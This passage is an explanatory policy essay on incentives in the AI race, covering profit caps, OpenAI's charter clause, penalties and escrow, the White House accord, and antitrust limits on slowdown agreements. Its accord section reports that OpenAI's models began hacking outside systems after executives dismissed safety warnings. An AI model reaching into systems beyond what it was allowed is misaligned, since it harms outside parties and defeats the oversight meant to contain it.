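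The restructuring matters most for the largest prizes, where it greatly reduced the nonprofit's share. Suppose the caps had let investors keep $1 trillion in total and OpenAI won a prize of $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received 90 percent of it, so a rival that valued the nonprofit's work as highly as its own profits would have faced a gap of only 0.1. Now that the foundation owns 26 percent, the gap is 0.74. If the prize were $500 billion, the caps would have left the nonprofit with nothing, while its shares would now bring it $130 billion. Shares it already owns are also harder to take away than a promise of profits above the caps.

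No rival made a similar promise, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise by the leading company alone can still help, because its donations make losing less bad for the company in second place. A promise by the second-place company has no such effect, because it doesn't change what that company gets if it loses. In reality, OpenAI's rivals probably valued its nonprofit much less than their own profits, so the cap may have done little to make them less eager to win.

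OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would take a competitor out of the race without sharing the prize. Suppose three companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and losers get nothing. The leader is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival, and its safety is 0.3. If the second company drops out, the lead grows to 0.6 and the leader can raise its safety to 0.6.

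The charter promise is hard to rely on because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. It would have to make that judgment just when the prize seemed nearest, and many people at AI companies believe their own company is the safest. OpenAI could also keep the promise to one rival and still have to race another it didn't trust.

Some companies already own parts of their competitors. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring. If Google were behind Anthropic and would otherwise get nothing from Anthropic's victory, a 14 percent stake would reduce Google's gap from 1 to 0.86. With a lead of 0.3, Anthropic could then raise its safety from 0.3 to about 0.35. The effect is small, and it would disappear if Google were ahead, because Anthropic doesn't own part of Google and would have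 as much reason to overtake it as before.

A supplier with stakes in several developers, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, cares less about which of them wins. But it sells more chips when they all race, so it doesn't necessarily want them to slow down.

### Making unsafe deployment expensive

Penalties make moving first less attractive but leave the reward for coming second unchanged. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a disaster doesn't deter either company from deploying, because each would suffer it no matter which one deployed. A penalty that only the deploying company pays does deter that company.

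In the earlier example, deployment costs $10 billion, is 80 percent likely to be safe, and would cost each player $100 billion if it went wrong. A player deploys once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. The two players together gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds $62.5 billion, because a disaster would cost them $200 billion between them. If I is the cost of deployment, q the chance that it is safe, P the penalty for a disaster and f the loser's share of the prize, a player deploys when the prize exceeds:

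**(I + (1 − q)P) / (q(1 − 2f))**

| Penalty for causing a disaster | Loser's share of the prize | A player deploys when the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $12.5 billion |
| $100 billion | None | $37.5 billion |
| $200 billion | None | $62.5 billion |
| None | 20% | $20.8 billion |
| None | 40% | $62.5 billion |
| $100 billion | 20% | $62.5 billion |

The penalty needed to prevent deployment at a combined loss is therefore $200 billion, twice the harm to each player. A company that deploys at that point still expects to lose $20 billion, including the penalty. It deploys anyway because it would lose just as much if its rival deployed.

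No court would be left to collect this penalty after an existential disaster, and no company could set aside twice the cost of such a disaster in advance. The paper therefore presents the penalty as a guide for serious accidents that people would survive, and notes that a smaller penalty would still delay deployment.

It also proposes that a company place money with an independent custodian before deployment, and lose it by deploying without a safety certificate from an independent body, even if nothing goes wrong. This penalty can be much smaller than a penalty for a disaster because the company would be certain to pay it, while only one deployment in five ends in disaster in the example. Losing $40 billion for skipping certification would therefore delay deployment as much as a $200 billion penalty for a disaster. The regulator would still need a test to distinguish safe systems from unsafe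 ones.

Insurance could help with ordinary accidents. If the law required developers to insure against all the damage they might cause, a company with few assets could no longer ignore harm it couldn't pay for. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers' safety work and charge careless companies more. But an insurer can't pay out after a disaster that destroys the insurer too.

The paper also suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a specified event happens, in this case the deployment of AI without certification. If outside investors supplied the money, they would bear the loss, so the bond would deter the company only through the interest they charged.

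A fixed penalty deters companies less as the prize grows. A company that expected to win $1 trillion would accept losing $40 billion to go first. The amount shared grows with the prize, so if the loser received half, neither company would gain by going first, however large the prize. The paper recommends using penalties and sharing together.

It also recommends sharing because inspections can backfire. If inspectors can show a leader that its rival is far from finishing, the leader can safely wait. But if they show a laggard that its rival is nearly finished, the laggard may deploy an unfinished system. It would have less reason to do this if it were going to receive part of the prize.

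In this model, a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because a higher estimate of the harm cancels out of each player's decision. It would help only if it led governments to introduce penalties or make developers share the winnings. The model is probably too pessimistic about real companies, since an accident could also frighten away customers and staff, but those losses are small next to a very large prize.

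### Why a rule differs from restraint

A company that slows down alone lowers its chance of winning, but a rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. In the earlier example, a company that would get nothing if it lost had an expected payoff of 54 if it released immediately and 47.5 if it tested for three months first. If a rule made its rival wait as well, the company's chance of winning would stay at 60 percent, and its expected payoff from testing would rise to at least 57.

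A limit that binds every developer works without making any of them share the winnings or care more about safety. In Gan's calibration, it reduces the risk about four times as much as the same limit on one company alone.

But companies would still be tempted to cheat on a common rule, because one that secretly continues its research while the others obey gains the whole advantage of a lead. The rule therefore needs inspectors who can detect hidden research, and penalties large enough to deter a company that expects an enormous prize.

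### The White House accord

Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document followed a series of alarming safety failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

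As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

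The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it mentions that Congress might later turn its steps into law. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI or require companies to publish their audits.

Supporters can point out that six competitors accepted outside evaluation at the same time, so none of them falls behind the others by paying for it. The accord also took effect without waiting for Congress, and a later law could build on it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

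According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have helped, since internal controls can't prevent this if executives ignore them. But an auditor and an independent board committee could prevent it only if they had the power to delay a model, and the accord doesn't penalize a company that overrules them.

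Gan mainly criticizes the accord for leaving each company with as much to gain from speeding up as before. Audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but in the model companies respond by racing faster, which undoes part of the benefit. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change what companies gain from speeding up. But the model doesn't include monitoring or board oversight, so it can't show how many accidents the audits would prevent. An audit that catches one dangerous system before release could do a lot of good even if the race doesn't slow down.

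### Safety agreement or cartel?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to do less for their customers, and an agreement to slow down AI can look like a violation. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research that mainly wins customers from the other. If they agree to spend $5 billion each, both earn $5 billion more a year, whether or not anyone is safer, and their customers wait longer for better models. Regulators therefore can't take the companies' support for a slowdown as evidence that it is necessary.

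Days after the leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026),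 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

A company that wants a common rule could reasonably prefer a law and still ask for permission to make a private agreement until Congress passes one. But a broad exemption would protect harmful agreements as well as useful ones, so the suspicion is understandable.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI companies several ways to work together on safety.

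Courts judge many joint projects by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Shared safety tests are easier to justify this way than a speed limit, because they can help companies sell better products, while a speed limit's main benefit is avoiding a catastrophe. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts may count such a benefit, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Shared standards therefore carry the least legal risk, but the race models suggest that a shared speed limit would reduce the danger much more.

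A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. It could still protect the companies that are already ahead, because newcomers can't catch up if every developer has to move at the same pace. Exempting developers that use less than a certain amount of computing power would leave room for newcomers, but the exemption would have to end before their systems became dangerous.

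### What sharing would cost

Sharing the winnings makes companies compete less hard, which is its purpose but also its main drawback. In a two-player Tullock contest, splitting a prize of 100 into 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser cuts each player's spending from 25 to 5. Society gains from this reduction if most of the extra spending would have gone into a dangerous race, but patients lose if it would have produced safe medicines sooner.

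A windfall clause limits this drawback by applying only to extremely large profits, so companies keep the ordinary rewards for making useful products. If every losing company were sure of a payment, some companies might join the race just to receive it, and each new one could add to the danger. Paying the money to good causes avoids this problem. However, payments to losing companies would influence companies that care only about profit, while donations to causes they don't value might not.

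### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement that leaves out a serious competitor may not last. Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only if everyone signs, which gives each developer a veto. A speed limit can start with fewer members, but if it delayed them by a year, an outsider who had been six months behind would finish six months ahead. Members who foresaw this would have little reason to obey. The White House accord covers five American developers and a chipmaker, but no Chinese companies.

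Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that liability and windfall clauses both need an authority that can force companies to comply, and that no such authority exists worldwide. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker instead. It would pair companies that could benefit from sharing chips, data or research, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment research. Companies would take part because finding a partner and checking its compliance themselves would cost more than the fee.

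But sharing resources also helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. The fee is supposed to cover the extra expected harm, but nobody can measure that harm well. If the research the fee pays for also makes AI more capable, as alignment research often does, the broker could speed up the race it was meant to ease. Kapelko shows that arranging more deals would not solve this problem.

Outsiders may be less of a threat if they depend on the leaders. A developer that stays six months behind by copying the best models would slow down when the leaders did, and it couldn't easily overtake them, at least until it learned to make advances of its own.
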